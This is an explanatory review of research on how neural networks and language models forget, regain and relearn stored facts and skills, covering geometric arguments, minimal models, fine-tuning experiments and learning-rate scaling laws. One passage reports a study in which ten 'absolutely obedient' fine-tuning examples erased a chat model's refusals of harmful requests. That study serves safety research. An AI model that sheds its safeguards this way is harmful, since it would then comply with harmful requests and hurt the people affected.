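In *Unicycling Helps Your French*, Harvey and Stone (1995) trained a damaged network on new items. They offered an analogy, which they warned students not to take literally: if French and unicycling used the same connections in the brain, a student who had forgotten some French could prepare for an exam by briefly riding a unicycle.

The argument treats the network's weights as a point in a space with one dimension for each weight. Let A be the point where the network performs the old task perfectly, and B the point where the weights are after forgetting. B lies on a sphere of radius r around A. Let C be the solution to an unrelated task, at a larger distance d from A. If training moves the weights straight from B towards C, and that path passes through the inside of the sphere, the weights at first move closer to A and the network improves on the old task.

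The line misses the sphere only when B lies on roughly the same side of A as C does. More exactly, the cosine of the angle between the directions from A to B and from A to C has to exceed r/d. In a space with many dimensions, two random directions are nearly always close to a right angle, so the line seldom misses. If C is about 20 times as far from A as B is, Harvey and Stone's formula gives a 48% chance of a miss with two weights, about 31% with 100 and about 6% with 1,000.

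Improvement can be very likely but small. If the directions from A to B and C are at a right angle and C is 20 times as far from A as B is, the network gets about 0.1% closer to A before it starts to move away. If C is 1.41 times as far, the network gets 18% closer, a third of the way along the path from B to C. In both cases it ends up further from A than it started, so the improvement is temporary.

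Harvey and Stone tested the prediction on a network with the same layout and training as the one from 1987. They disrupted it in the same way, by training it on five new pairs, and then trained it on another five for 50 epochs. They did this 380 times with different combinations of new pairs. After the first epoch on the last five pairs, performance on the original 100 had improved in 241 runs, or 63.4%. After the fifth epoch, it was still improved in fewer than half of the runs.

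They then replaced the disruptive training with a random displacement of about the same length. This time 248 of the 380 runs (65.3%) improved after the first epoch, and the share stayed above half for all 50 epochs. The longer-lasting effect fits the theory, since only random displacement meets its assumption that B could lie anywhere on the sphere. But the runs all started from one trained network and used only 20 sets of new pairs, so they are not independent tests.

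The effect was weaker than the geometry predicts, and Harvey and Stone give several possible reasons. Training seldom moves the weights in a straight line, and disruptive training does not push them in a random direction. A new task also has many solutions, and the network may move toward the nearest one instead of an independently chosen C. The displacement may also involve far fewer dimensions than there are weights.

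Hinton suggested another explanation to Harvey and Stone. Training on the new pairs might make the network's outputs less extreme, which can reduce squared error on the old pairs without bringing back any of the old answers. Harvey and Stone reported only how many runs improved, not by how much, so their results cannot rule this out.

Stone and Jupp's fourth theorem compares new learning with relearning in the linear network. Learning n₂ new random items removes as much of the old damage as relearning n₂ old ones, because the new inputs span the same number of dimensions. But the network must also learn the new items' answers, and the weight changes this requires disturb the old items. On average, new learning therefore helps the unrehearsed items no more than relearning does, and it may harm them.

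### The scrambled keyboard

In 2001, Stone, Hunkin and Hornby tested the effect in people. *Distributed Representations Accelerate Evolution of Adaptive Behaviours* describes how participants learned the positions of letters on a nonstandard computer keyboard, forgot some over time, and then relearned a portion of the positions. Their memory for the positions they had not relearned also improved.

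In a control condition, participants learned something new instead of relearning old positions. Stone and Jupp report that they recovered less, as the fourth theorem predicts. Practice with the task is therefore unlikely to explain all of the improvement. However, each key on a keyboard holds only one letter, so someone who knows where some letters are has fewer places to consider for the others. This could help without any change to the memories themselves.

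Other evidence from people is mixed. Stone and Jupp cite two studies of surface dyslexia, a reading disorder, in which treatment on some words helped with others, and a 2001 study by Atkins that found no such recovery. Psychologists have long known that showing people part of a list they learned can make them recall less of the rest. Serra and Nairne found in 2000 that showing people some words from a learned row helped them recall the others if the words shown were in their original places. That fits the keyboard result, but Stone and Jupp point out that nothing in the network models corresponds to it.

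The theory predicts recovery in people only if human forgetting resembles a random displacement. Stone and Jupp wrote in 2008 that nobody knew whether learned behaviours fade because synapses weaken or because small random changes build up in them. Some strengthened synapses had stayed stable, though with fluctuations, for up to a year. Stone and Jupp suggested that evolution might have favoured random change because it allows recovery, even though it tends to strengthen connections on average and so uses more energy than letting them weaken.

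### Which assumptions fail in a language model

The proofs assume a linear network, random inputs and, in the first case, a random displacement. A large language model violates all three assumptions.

A language model has many layers, and the effect of changing one weight depends on the values of the others. But when the weights change very little, the output changes almost linearly. The derivation then holds approximately if x stands for the list of slopes of the output with respect to every weight. Long training on other text can move the weights too far for this approximation. Stone and Jupp warn that their results may not apply to some nonlinear networks.

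The inputs are not random either, because facts share words, grammar and often a subject, and this matters a great deal in a model with billions of weights. If the inputs were random, retraining on ten facts in a network with a million weights would remove only 0.001% of the squared error on any other fact. But if half of each input's squared length lies along a direction common to all of them and the rest is random, the ten retrained inputs span about 45% of the squared length of every other input. Retraining after a random displacement of the weights then reduces the expected squared error on the other facts by about 45%, however many weights the network has. Palit, Draye and colleagues (2026), in *When Forgetting is not Catastrophic*, use inputs of this form, part shared and part specific to each fact, in a small model of how language models store facts.

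Shared structure also makes generalisation more likely, so a large improvement on unrehearsed facts is harder to interpret in a language model than in a network trained on random items. Researchers who retrain a language model on some suppressed facts and test it on others therefore need the comparison with an untrained network even more than Atkins and Murre did.

The displacement in a language model comes mostly from training on other text, which pushes the weights in particular directions. In *A Deafening Silence*, Han, Song and Park (2026) continued training several language models on Korean text and measured how much worse they became at predicting English and computer code. A language model scores each possible next token using output weights specific to that token. Tokens that seldom appear in the Korean text are almost never the correct next token, so training keeps pushing their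 scores down. Freezing the output weights with the smallest gradients, most of which belong to such tokens, prevented 31% to 51% of the forgetting in five models.

That is a steady push in one direction, not a random displacement. It isn't uniform shrinking either, since turning off weight decay made almost no difference to forgetting in one model and only a small difference in another. Editing the affected output weights after training recovered less than 5% of what the model had forgotten, although freezing them during training had prevented far more of the forgetting. In a linear network, by contrast, undoing part of a random displacement would on average remove a matching part of the error.

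The fraction n₂/n therefore cannot predict how much a language model will recover, which depends more on the direction of the damage. If training on other text has shifted many facts in the same way, retraining on a few of them can correct the shift for all, but if it has damaged each fact separately, the model has to relearn each one. Palit and colleagues find both kinds of damage when they train language models on new facts, and the common shift appears first.

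## How stored facts become unreachable and then return

A language model can stop giving the right answer for two reasons. Later training may have gradually damaged the stored fact (erosion), or the fact may still be in the weights although the model no longer outputs it (loss of access). Palit and colleagues found both in a single training run. When they trained a model on new biographies, it forgot most of an older set within about 50 steps. With further training it recovered some of the older facts, though none of them had reappeared in the training data, and then slowly lost them again.

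### Earlier evidence that lost answers are still stored

In 2024, Suhas Kotha, Jacob Springer and Aditi Raghunathan found that fine-tuned models regained lost abilities when prompts looked less like the fine-tuning data. They proposed that fine-tuning leaves these abilities in place but makes the model too likely to treat any prompt as an example of the newest task.

Sun, Yang and colleagues (2024), in *Unveiling and Addressing Pseudo Forgetting in Large Language Models*, looked for more direct evidence in larger models that had learned a series of language tasks. When asked whether one sentence follows from another, one model replied "Health and Wellness", a category from a later task. For each old task, the researchers took 100 questions that a model used to get right and now got wrong, and searched for a string of meaningless tokens to add to each question. With these strings, the models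 answered more than 90% of the questions correctly. However, the search optimised each string towards the right answer or the opening of a correct explanation. When a task has only a few possible answers, such a search might also succeed on a model that had really lost the ability.

Zheng, Cai and colleagues (2025), in *Spurious Forgetting in Continual Learning of Language Models*, named the effect spurious forgetting and tested it by retraining. They fine-tuned a chat model on ten examples that taught it to be absolutely obedient, and its safety score on harmful requests fell from 100% to 0%. Retraining it on ten harmful requests paired with refusals brought the score back to about 99%. But refusing is one general habit, and ten examples might be enough to largely teach it from scratch.

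Zheng and colleagues ran a stricter test with facts. They trained a model from scratch on 100,000 invented people, taught it to answer questions about them, and then trained it on questions about 20,000 new people. Accuracy on the old questions fell from nearly 100% to about 10% within 150 steps. They then retrained copies of the model on half of the old questions and tested them on the other half. One invented person's birthday gives no clue to another's, so the retraining could not have supplied the tested answers. Even after all the training on new people, the retrained model answered 96% of the tested questions correctly.

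Zheng and colleagues concluded that the model had kept its knowledge but lost what they call task alignment, the ability to apply that knowledge to a task. Keeping the lowest layers fixed while the model learned about the new people raised its final accuracy on the old questions from 11% to 44%.

Zucchet, Bornschein and colleagues (2025) reported a similar collapse in *How do language models learn facts?* but interpreted it as corruption of the stored facts. Their model had learned facts about 64,000 invented people. It lost many of them in the first few hundred steps of training on new people, before it had learned much about the new ones. The forgetting was worse when there were more new people, and mixing in old biographies only partly prevented it. The model's attention patterns, which set how much it draws on each earlier word, hardly changed. A small network without attention layers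 behaved in the same way, so the damage was probably in the weights that store the associations. But a change to those weights could either hide facts or destroy them, and Nicolas Zucchet later worked with Palit on the study that distinguishes these possibilities.

Recovery before retraining also had a precedent. In *Reawakening knowledge*, Yang, Jones and colleagues (2024) repeatedly fine-tuned a language model on 100 news articles in a fixed order. In the second round, the loss on the first article rose until about the 60th article and then fell. More than half of the forgetting had disappeared before the model saw the first article again. The effect vanished when they shuffled the order, so it depends on the material repeating in a regular cycle.

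### A collapse that reverses without old data

Palit and colleagues trained a small transformer, the network design behind today's language models, on two sets of 2,000 invented people, each with six attributes such as birthplace and employer. They randomly split the possible answers for each attribute into two halves, then gave people in set A answers only from the first half and people in set B answers only from the second. They trained the model until it recalled every fact in both sets, even in phrasings it had not seen for that person.

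They then fine-tuned it on 500 new people whose answers all came from the second half. Recall of set B hardly changed. Recall of set A fell to 12%, partly recovered, and then slowly declined to 29% after 1,200 steps. This model had only attention layers. In another version that also had feed-forward layers, as ordinary transformers do, recall of set A fell only to 53% after 30 steps, then rose to 93% before declining to about 75%.

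Because the answers were arbitrary, learning about the new people could not have taught the model where the old ones were born, so the facts that came back must have been in the weights all along. Harvey and Stone's damaged network also tended to improve on old pairs while learning unrelated ones.

This kind of recovery can distort a measurement of relearning. If someone had started retraining the model on set A at the lowest point, its recovery curve would have risen steeply, and part of that rise would have happened without the retraining. To find out how much, they would have to train a second copy on the new people alone.

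### A minimal model of the collapse

To find the cause, Palit and colleagues built a much simpler network that only looks up facts. Each fact has a key, which stands for the person and attribute in question, and a value, which is the answer. The key of fact i is

kᵢ = √α μ + √(1 − α) eᵢ

where μ is a direction that all keys share, eᵢ is a random direction specific to the fact, and α is the shared fraction of the key's squared length. Keys in a language model have a shared part because many facts appear in the same kind of sentence, for example one that gives somebody's hometown. In the main simulations α is 0.5.

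The network turns the key into a representation hᵢ, and then into a list zᵢ with a score for each possible answer:

hᵢ = W₁kᵢ

zᵢ = W₂ (√d hᵢ / |hᵢ|)

W₁ and W₂ are tables of weights, and d is the number of entries in hᵢ. Dividing by |hᵢ|, the length of the representation, is called normalisation. It gives every representation the same length before it reaches the last layer, and transformers do this too. The network learns 128 facts in set A and 128 in set B, then trains on 128 new facts. Set A uses 16 of the 32 possible answers, and set B and the new facts use the other 16.

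Training on a new fact b changes W₁ in proportion to −δ_b k_bᵀ, where δ_b is the slope of that fact's loss with respect to its representation. This also moves the representation of every old fact a, by an amount proportional to −(k_b · k_a)δ_b. The random parts of two keys are nearly at right angles, so k_b · k_a is close to α for every pair. Averaging over the new facts gives

dhₐ/dt ≈ −α δ̄

where δ̄ is the average of δ_b. Nothing on the right depends on which old fact a is, so all the old representations move together.

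At the start of fine-tuning, the network's guesses for the new keys range over all 32 answers, but the right answers are all among the same 16. The errors on the new facts therefore have a common part, which raises the scores of those 16 answers and lowers the others. If the errors pointed in unrelated directions instead, δ̄ would be close to zero.

Suppose a person in set A comes from Boston. In set A's half of the answers, the network gives Boston a score of 6 and Denver a score of 2. In the other half, it gives Lyon a score of 1. If the common movement adds 7 to every score in Lyon's half, Lyon now has the highest score, 8. But Boston still scores 4 points higher than Denver, so the information that singles out Boston has survived.

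The simulation showed the same pattern. Recall of set A fell to 17%, but for 93% of its facts the right answer still ranked first among the 16 answers in its half. In the attention-only transformer, recall fell to 12% at its lowest point, but for 86% of the facts the right answer still ranked first in its half.

The collapse comes before the network has learned the new facts because the network learns what they have in common much faster than it learns each one. The loss is an average over 128 facts, so a fact's own error moves its representation with a weight of 1/128. The part of the error that all the new facts share moves every representation with a weight of α, or 0.5, which is 64 times as much.

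### Why normalisation brings the facts back

Normalisation fixes the total length of each representation, so a longer common shift shortens the part that distinguishes one fact from another. If the two parts are equally long, the distinguishing part is 71% as long as it would be without the shift. In the simulation, it had lost about a third of its length at the lowest point of the collapse.

At first, this shrinking helps with the new facts, because the network gives high probability to wrong answers about them. Suppose the individual part of a new fact gives a wrong answer a 4-point lead over the right one, and both answers are in the favoured half. In a choice between the two, the right answer has a probability of 1.8%. Shrinking the individual part to 70% cuts the lead to 2.8 points and raises the probability to 5.7%. Gradient descent therefore makes the shift longer.

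Once the network has learned the fact, the individual part favours the right answer, say by 4 points. The right answer then has a probability of 98.2% when the individual part is at full size but only 94.3% when it is at 70%, so gradient descent shortens the shift. Because the old representations share this shift, they move back with the new ones, and answers from set A can score highest again.

Palit and colleagues tested the explanation by removing one ingredient at a time:

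- **Shared keys:** As the shared part of the keys gets smaller, the collapse slows down, and eventually only gradual forgetting remains.
- **Concentrated answers:** If the new answers come from all 32 possibilities, the old representations still move together nearly as far. But the push towards one half of the answers is ten times weaker, and the collapse disappears.
- **Normalisation:** Without it, set A collapses and never recovers.

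Recall of set A recovered only to about 56%. Errors on the new facts drive the updates that shorten the shift, so these updates weaken as the network learns those facts, and some of the shift remains. The last layer, W₂, also develops a bias towards the new answers, and nothing reverses it. Keeping W₂ fixed during fine-tuning raised the recovered recall to 61%.

Each old representation also drifts separately, because its key overlaps slightly, by chance, with the random parts of the new keys. Nothing reverses this drift, so it accumulates and erodes the facts. When the network got a set A fact wrong, it gave the answer to the new fact with the most similar key twice as often as the answer to a randomly chosen new fact. *Two Timescales of Forgetting in Fine-tuning of Language Models* also reports that representations drift slowly in a transformer trained on an artificial grammar.

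To separate loss of access from erosion, Palit and colleagues removed the part of the change in W₁ that acts on the shared direction μ. When recall of set A was at its lowest, this raised it from 17% to 100%. After about 1,000 steps, it raised recall from 55% to 91%, so most of the facts still missing at that stage were inaccessible rather than destroyed.

Over a longer period, erosion mattered more than the collapse. When Palit and colleagues blocked changes along μ throughout fine-tuning, recall of set A never collapsed, but after 5,000 steps it was 45%, compared with 51% after ordinary fine-tuning.

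In the minimal model, rehearsing a few old facts also improves recall of the rest. Including 16 of the 128 set A facts in the training raised the lowest recall of the other 112 from 17% to 50%, but raised their final recall only from 54% to 62%. Rehearsal counteracts the shift that all facts share, but it does little about damage specific to each one.

### Removing the shift from trained models

Palit and colleagues then tested the explanation in the transformer. For each set A fact, they measured how the scores of the possible answers had changed since fine-tuning began. They averaged these changes over all the people in the set, separately for each attribute, and subtracted the average from each person's scores. This eliminated the collapse and left only the slow decline, even though an average over 2,000 people can't be used to work out where any one of them was born. In the version with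 feed-forward layers, the subtraction raised recall at the lowest point from 53% to 99%.

The timing also fits the explanation. Across five combinations of learning rate and batch size, the lowest point came between steps 34 and 100, but the model had always learned between 36% and 44% of the new facts by that point. Recovery therefore depends on how far the new learning has progressed, not on a fixed number of steps. With only 125 new people, however, recovery did not begin until the model had learned 89% of the new facts, so the percentage is not universal. Higher learning rates also made the collapse deeper, which the theory does not explain.

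The next test used OLMo 2 1B, a small open language model pretrained on ordinary text. Palit and colleagues tracked 422 real-world facts, 87% of which the model recalled before fine-tuning. In one run, they fine-tuned it on 250 invented people with randomly assigned employers, birth cities, citizenships and languages. In another, they used 1,415 facts about real products whose manufacturers the model did not know. In both runs, no new answer began with the same token as an old one.

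With the invented people, recall of the old facts fell to 28% by step 80, when the model had learned only 3% of the new facts. It then partly recovered, to 38% at step 400. With the real products, recall fell more slowly but never recovered. Palit and colleagues attribute the difference to how much can be inferred from a name. An invented person's name gives no clue to their employer, but a car's name suggests that its maker is a car company. A shared shift can therefore keep helping the model choose among manufacturers, so training never reverses it.

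The tracked facts in OLMo appear in many kinds of prompt, so Palit and colleagues had no single set of representations to average and edited the weights instead. For each weight matrix in the model's layers, they calculated the total change since fine-tuning began and removed its largest component, the single pattern that accounts for the largest share of the change. In the minimal model, this component is almost exactly the one that produces the common shift. The table shows recall of the old facts with and without the edit. For the two small transformers, "early" means the bottom of the collapse and "late" means step 1,200. For OLMo, they mean steps 80 and 400.

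| Model and new facts | Early, unedited | Early, edited | Late, unedited | Late, edited |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Attention-only transformer, invented people | 12% | 57% | 29% | 37% |
| Transformer with feed-forward layers, invented people | 54% | 100% | 73% | 88% |
| OLMo 2 1B, invented people | 28% | 77% | 38% | 70% |
| OLMo 2 1B, real products | 73% | 88% | 55% | 79% |

Removing a random component of the same size made no difference. With the real products, the edit restored 24 of the 32 percentage points the model had lost by step 400. A steady decline in recall can therefore result mostly from lost access to stored facts, even if further training never reverses it.

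The edit also removed some new knowledge, cutting recall of the facts about invented people from 90% to 40% at step 400, so it might simply have undone part of the fine-tuning. To check this, Palit and colleagues compared edited and unedited models that knew the same number of new facts. When both knew 34% of the facts about real products, the edited model recalled 88% of the old facts and the unedited one recalled 73%. No earlier stage of the fine-tuning had that combination of old and new knowledge.

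O'Neill, Kirkby and colleagues (2026), in *Can a Language Model Continually Learn Facts in its Weights?*, found a different sign that facts can remain stored after recall fails. They taught a language model twenty invented facts, one after another. When they taught each fact by repeating a single statement, the model ended up answering only 1% of questions about earlier facts correctly. Over three runs, it failed every question about a fact in 54 cases. In the median of these cases, a sentence stating the fact still retained 69% of its original increase in log-probability.

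A model can keep that much and still answer incorrectly. Suppose learning a fact raised the log-probability of its sentence by 10, and 6.9 of that increase remains. The sentence is then about 1,000 times as probable as before the model learned the fact, but 22 times less probable than just afterwards, so a newer answer can easily be more probable. About 69% of the wrong answers in these cases contained material from a fact the model had learned later.

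O'Neill and colleagues call this evidence indirect, because they tested one sentence per fact and did not show that the model could recover the answers. General damage to the model may also explain some of the failures. Teaching the facts with varied examples preserved far more of the earlier facts, but the model's score on unrelated questions still fell from 81% to 62%.

### When forgetting does not reverse

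When Palit and colleagues fine-tuned the transformer on new people whose answers came from both halves, recall of sets A and B declined slowly and steadily. In the version with feed-forward layers, recall was still 94% after 1,000 steps. The loss was much smaller than in the collapse, but more training on the new people did not reverse it. The errors on the new facts no longer favoured one half of the answers, so most of the forgetting came from changes specific to each fact.

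Zucchet and colleagues' results do not fully fit this account. They generated their new people the same way as the old ones, without separating the answers into halves, yet recall still collapsed quickly. Concentrated answers are therefore unlikely to be the only cause of a sudden collapse. The experiments on set A also do not show how much of the loss in Zucchet and colleagues' work was reversible.

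Recovery also requires that the network has the capacity to store both old and new knowledge. Marek, Cho and Qiu found in *Forgetting in Language Models* (2026) that models pretrained close to their storage capacity could not learn new information without overwriting some of the old. The networks in Palit and colleagues' controlled experiments had learned all the old facts perfectly and could also learn the new ones.

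Damage to the last layer may also build up in longer training. In the minimal model, the output weights for set A's answers changed by only about 5% during the collapse, because training hardly changes an answer's weights once the network gives that answer almost no probability. But that model uses plain gradient descent. Adam, a common optimiser for language models, divides each weight's step by the typical size of its recent gradients, so even a tiny gradient can cause a full-sized step if it keeps the same sign.

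Han and colleagues identified this as the reason the output weights of unused tokens kept moving when they trained models on 40 million tokens of Korean text. The models also forgot more when the new text contained less of the old vocabulary. In a model with 410 million parameters, the loss on other kinds of text rose by 0.04 after training on mathematics, 0.08 after computer code and 0.66 after Korean. Repairing the output weights afterwards restored very little, so long training on text that lacks a subject's vocabulary may do lasting damage that does not show up after a few hundred steps of training on invented biographies.

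## How long traces last while training continues

Palit and colleagues followed most of their models for about a thousand steps, long enough to see recall collapse, partly return and begin a slow decline. Luo, Lee and colleagues, in *Two Timescales of Forgetting in Fine-tuning of Language Models*, continued for up to ten million steps. Their networks soon stopped producing material that was no longer in the training text but kept recognising it for far longer. How long recognition lasts depends on the learning rate and weight decay, and simple formulas describe both effects.

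### A grammar that loses half its rules

It is hard to separate what a model recognises from what it writes when the text is ordinary, so Luo and colleagues used an artificial language, the Random Hierarchy Model, which builds each string from the top down. Each symbol turns into a pair of symbols on the level below, and this repeats down to the tokens the model reads. Every symbol has several possible pairs, which act as synonyms. No pair belongs to two symbols, so each string has only one derivation.

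In a small version with two levels, the top symbol P becomes either QR or RQ. Q becomes either "a b" or "c d", and R becomes either "b d" or "d a". One possible string is "c d b d", from P → QR, Q → "c d" and R → "b d". If "c d" disappears from the training text, a model that adapts to the change should stop writing "c d". But when given a string that starts with "c d", the model can still use the link it learned between that pair and Q to predict that R comes next.

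The main experiment had four levels, 16 tokens per string, 24 symbols on each level and six rules for expanding each symbol into a pair, which allows about 11 trillion strings. Luo and colleagues trained a transformer with 12.6 million parameters on fresh strings for a million steps. They then deleted three of the six rules for every symbol and continued training on strings that used only the other three, which make up one in 32,768 of the original strings. They never penalised the deleted rules directly or showed the model any old strings. The new text also contained no new rules to learn, so there were unusually few causes of forgetting other than disuse.

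To test the output, the researchers had the model write 8,192 strings at each checkpoint and worked out which rules it had used. To test the representation, they took a string made with the kept rules, swapped one pair for a deleted synonym, and compared the model's internal activity before and after the swap. If the model still treats the two pairs as synonyms, its activity hardly changes, because the same next token follows both strings. For comparison, they also swapped in a different symbol to measure how much the activity changes when the meaning changes.

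They also trained a simple classifier, using only strings with kept rules, to read a symbol from the model's activity. It could succeed on strings with deleted rules only if the model represented both kinds of string in the same way. Finally, they measured how well the model predicted an allowed ending after a context full of deleted rules.

### Output stops first

The share of deleted rules in the model's output fell from a half to almost zero early in the restricted training, with the lowest-level rules disappearing first. Each level took about 1.7 times as long as the one below it, so the top-level rules took about five times as long to disappear as the bottom ones. Removing a high-level rule changes the next-token probabilities less, because the choices on the levels below dilute its effect, and training corrects a smaller error more slowly. Luo and colleagues could fully justify the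 calculation behind this explanation only for the bottom level, and why it also fits the other levels is an open problem.

The representations stayed almost unchanged for orders of magnitude more steps. They then began to fail at about the same time on every level the researchers tested. The model's predictions after contexts with deleted rules got worse over the same period.

The model did not resume using deleted rules when it was shown them. Luo and colleagues gave it the first half of a string from the full grammar and had it generate the second half. Nearly every choice within the second half used a kept rule. Yet the second half usually fitted the first, which required the model to identify the symbol behind pairs it no longer generated. Much later in training, it began to generate second halves that did not fit, almost only after first halves containing deleted rules. A model can therefore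 still interpret old material well when prompting with that material no longer makes the model produce it.

### Steady pushes and random drift

Under Adam, the optimiser that Luo and colleagues used, each weight moves by roughly the learning rate η at every step. How far the weight ends up from its starting value after t steps depends on whether the steps point in the same direction.

If the new text keeps pushing a weight the same way, the distances add up to ηt. Moving it a distance D therefore takes

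t = D / η

steps. If the pushes are noise, each step is as likely to go up as down. The squared distance then grows by η² per step on average, because steps in opposite directions cancel in the long run but their squares do not. After t steps the typical distance is η√t, and reaching D takes

t = (D / η)²

steps. If steady pushes suppress the output and random drift destroys the representation, a threefold cut in the learning rate should make suppression take 3 times as many steps and loss of the representation 9 times as many.

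The table shows this for a weight that has to move 0.01, at the three learning rates that Luo and colleagues tested. The distance is only illustrative.

| Learning rate | Steps with a steady push | Steps with random drift |
|---|---:|---:|
| 0.0003 | 33 | 1,100 |
| 0.0001 | 100 | 10,000 |
| 0.00003 | 333 | 111,000 |

The measurements followed both laws. The output curves for the three rates coincided when the researchers multiplied the number of steps by the learning rate, and the representation curves coincided when they multiplied it by the square of the learning rate. Neither set of curves coincided under the other scaling. Late in training, the model's distance from its pretrained weights also grew roughly as the square root of the number of steps.

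Part of the slow damage could still have come from training continuing to suppress the output of deleted rules. To check this, Luo and colleagues changed the loss so that it ignored any wrong token once it was about 3,000 times less probable than the model's top token. The output of deleted rules then levelled off at a small value, but the representations decayed along the same curve as before. They concluded that noise in the updates causes the slow damage.

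Earlier theory had predicted this kind of drift. A large network has many settings of its weights that do equally well on the current data, and training noise moves it slowly among them. *The Marginal Value of Momentum for Small Learning Rate SGD* (2023) describes how these small movements add up over a time proportional to 1/η² in plain gradient descent too. In *Stochastic Gradient Descent-Induced Drift of Representation in a Two-Layer Neural Network*, Pashakhanloo and Koulakov (2023) found that the random choice of training examples is enough to make representations drift, and that the representations of frequently seen inputs drift more slowly.

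The two laws also mean that training at a lower learning rate preserves more old knowledge for the same amount of adaptation. At a third of the learning rate, a model needs three times as many steps to adapt equally well to the new text. Over those 3t steps, it drifts randomly only 58% as far as it would in t steps at the higher rate, because (η/3) × √(3t) ≈ 0.58 × η√t.

### How weight decay shortens the trace

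Weight decay works alongside the noise. At every step it multiplies each weight by 1 − ηλ, where λ is the decay coefficient. With no other updates, the fraction of a weight left after t steps is

(1 − ηλ)ᵗ ≈ e^(−ηλt)

which reaches 37% after 1/(ηλ) steps and 5% after three times as many. Wang and Aitchison (2024), in *How to set AdamW's weight decay*, showed that the same number describes how long a trained network retains its individual updates. Its weights are a moving average of past updates, in which an update from t steps ago counts for e^(−ηλt) as much as the newest one.

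Language models typically use a decay coefficient of 0.1, according to *Straight to Zero* (2025). At a learning rate of 0.0003, the time scale is 1/(0.0003 × 0.1), or about 33,000 steps, and it rises to about 333,000 steps at a learning rate of 0.00003.

Luo and colleagues added weight decay of various strengths to the restricted training. The network stopped producing the output of deleted rules just as quickly, because this happened long before 1/(ηλ) steps had passed. Weight decay shortened the life of the representations when 1/(ηλ) was less than the time noise alone needed to destroy them. Otherwise, noise did most of the damage first and weight decay made little difference.

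Cutting the learning rate to a third makes noise take nine times as long to do the same damage to a trace, but weight decay only three times as long. At a low enough learning rate, weight decay should therefore become the main reason traces fade.

In another set of runs, each training step also pulled every weight slightly back towards its pretrained value. The deleted rules disappeared from the output just as quickly, but when the pull was strong enough, the classifier could still read them almost perfectly at the end of the run. Suppressing the output evidently takes only a small change to the weights, which the gradient can maintain despite the pull.

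Larger language models also forget faster with stronger weight decay. In *How Much Can We Forget about Data Contamination?*, Bordt, Srinivas and colleagues (2024) added benchmark questions to the training text of a model with 124 million parameters, some of them 144 times. The model did much better on these questions than on similar ones it had not seen, but this advantage disappeared after another 12.5 billion tokens of new text. When the researchers instead repeated the same 100 million tokens, some of the advantage remained, so the new text needs to keep changing for the advantage to disappear completely.

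They then varied the weight decay coefficient. Forgetting took tens of thousands of steps at a coefficient of 0.1 but only about a hundred at the strongest setting. In every run, forgetting was faster than weight decay alone would predict, and it also happened without weight decay. Bordt and colleagues therefore treat the decay formula as an upper limit on how long a model remembers an example. By that measure, OLMo-7B, an open model with seven billion parameters, had lost the direct contribution of the first 40% of its training updates by the end of pretraining. For Meta's Llama 3 405B, they estimate the first 10%, assuming a coefficient of 0.1.

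These estimates apply to examples that never return. Later text keeps renewing what it has in common with earlier text, so a model does not lose everything it learned early on. Early updates also influence the course of all later training, even after their direct contribution has faded. Bordt and colleagues measured answers but never retrained the models on the forgotten questions, so relearning savings could have outlasted the accuracy advantage.

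### Relearning the deleted rules

Luo and colleagues measured relearning. They took copies of the network from different points in the restricted training, reset the optimiser and trained each copy on the full grammar again. They counted the steps until deleted rules made up 45% of the choices in its output, close to their 50% share in the full grammar. For comparison, they trained a randomly initialised network the same way.

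| Level of the deleted rules | Relearning after output stopped, before representations failed | Relearning at the latest point tested |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (bottom) | Slower than from random weights | Slower |
| 2 and 3 | Faster | Slower |
| 4 (top) | Faster, by the largest factor | Still faster |

At every level, relearning took more time after longer restricted training. This increase began while the classifier could still decode the deleted rules almost perfectly, so damage to the representations cannot fully explain it. The restricted training was still making the deleted rules less and less probable during that period, and retraining had to reverse this first. A longer relearning time can therefore reflect stronger suppression of knowledge that is still intact.

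The same effect explains the bottom level, where savings were negative from the start. An untrained network needs very few steps to learn which pairs of tokens go together, fewer than a network that has spent a long time learning never to produce half of those pairs. By contrast, an untrained network has to learn much more before it can use the top-level rules, because they depend on all the levels below them.

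These results come from a single network, and part of its advantage over random weights came from the half of the grammar it had retained. Luo and colleagues included a model with no earlier exposure when they repeated the experiment with natural language.

### A model that loses French

For this experiment they trained a transformer with 34 million parameters on web documents in which each sentence was randomly either English or French. Half of the sentences were machine translations, so the two languages covered the same subjects. After 100,000 steps, or 3.28 billion tokens, they trained it on English alone for another 100,000 steps.

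The model stopped writing French long before step 100. To test its representation of French, the researchers compared its internal activity on real sentences and on the same sentences with most of their words shuffled. A model that understands a language should represent the two differently. For French, the difference began to disappear after about 100 steps.

Another test measured how well the model predicted an English sentence that followed several French ones. Before step 100, relevant French sentences helped it as much as relevant English ones. By the end, the relevant French sentences helped hardly more than random French ones, much as in a model that had seen only English.

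They then retrained copies of the model on mixed English and French text and tracked its prediction of French. The copy from step 100 recovered almost immediately. The copies from step 1,000 onwards took much longer, nearly as long as a model trained only on English. So most of the savings disappeared within 33 million tokens of English, or 1% of the text used in pretraining. The English-only model still learned French from less text than a randomly initialised one, since some of what it had learned from English carried over.

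Weight decay cannot have caused the loss. With a learning rate of 0.00006 and a decay coefficient of 0.1, its time scale is about 167,000 steps, so after 1,000 steps it alone would have shrunk the weights by only 0.6%. The pattern was similar in runs without weight decay, in runs with French as the remaining language, and in runs with Turkish in place of French.

The gap between losing the output and losing the representation was far shorter here than in the artificial grammar. One likely reason, consistent with Han and colleagues' results, is that the restricted grammar still used all 24 tokens and every symbol, while the English-only text contained little of the French vocabulary.

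The separation was also less consistent in models built for practical use. Luo and colleagues trained two open code-writing models, with 0.5 and 1.5 billion parameters, on Python files that all followed one formatting style, and found similar time scales only in some cases. In the artificial grammar, replacing the rules on one level with new ones, instead of only deleting some, made the network lose and relearn the higher levels in stages. The two laws may therefore not apply unchanged to text that teaches a model new things.

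### A lost first language in speech models

Children adopted from abroad often lose their first language, but some traces remain. Korean-born adoptees who grew up in Sweden or the Netherlands relearned Korean sound contrasts as adults faster than people who had never heard Korean, though they had no such advantage in grammar. Researchers usually attribute these traces to a critical period, an early stage of development when the brain is especially ready to learn a language.

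Plantinga, Moore and colleagues (2026), in *Lost but not erased*, looked for the same effect in speech recognition models, which do not mature. Each model had 109 million parameters and learned to transcribe recordings in one language, such as German, for 8,400 updates. By then, the German model got about 14% of words wrong. The researchers then switched each model abruptly to another language, such as French, and kept the learning rate constant after an initial warm-up. Lowering the rate towards the end, as training schedules usually do, could have preserved traces of German simply by freezing the weights.

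Within 4,000 updates, the model's accuracy at predicting the next piece of a German transcript fell to 25.9%. It scored 25.4% when given the wrong audio, so it was hardly using the audio. In French it eventually reached 93.6%, compared with 93.7% for a model trained only on French.

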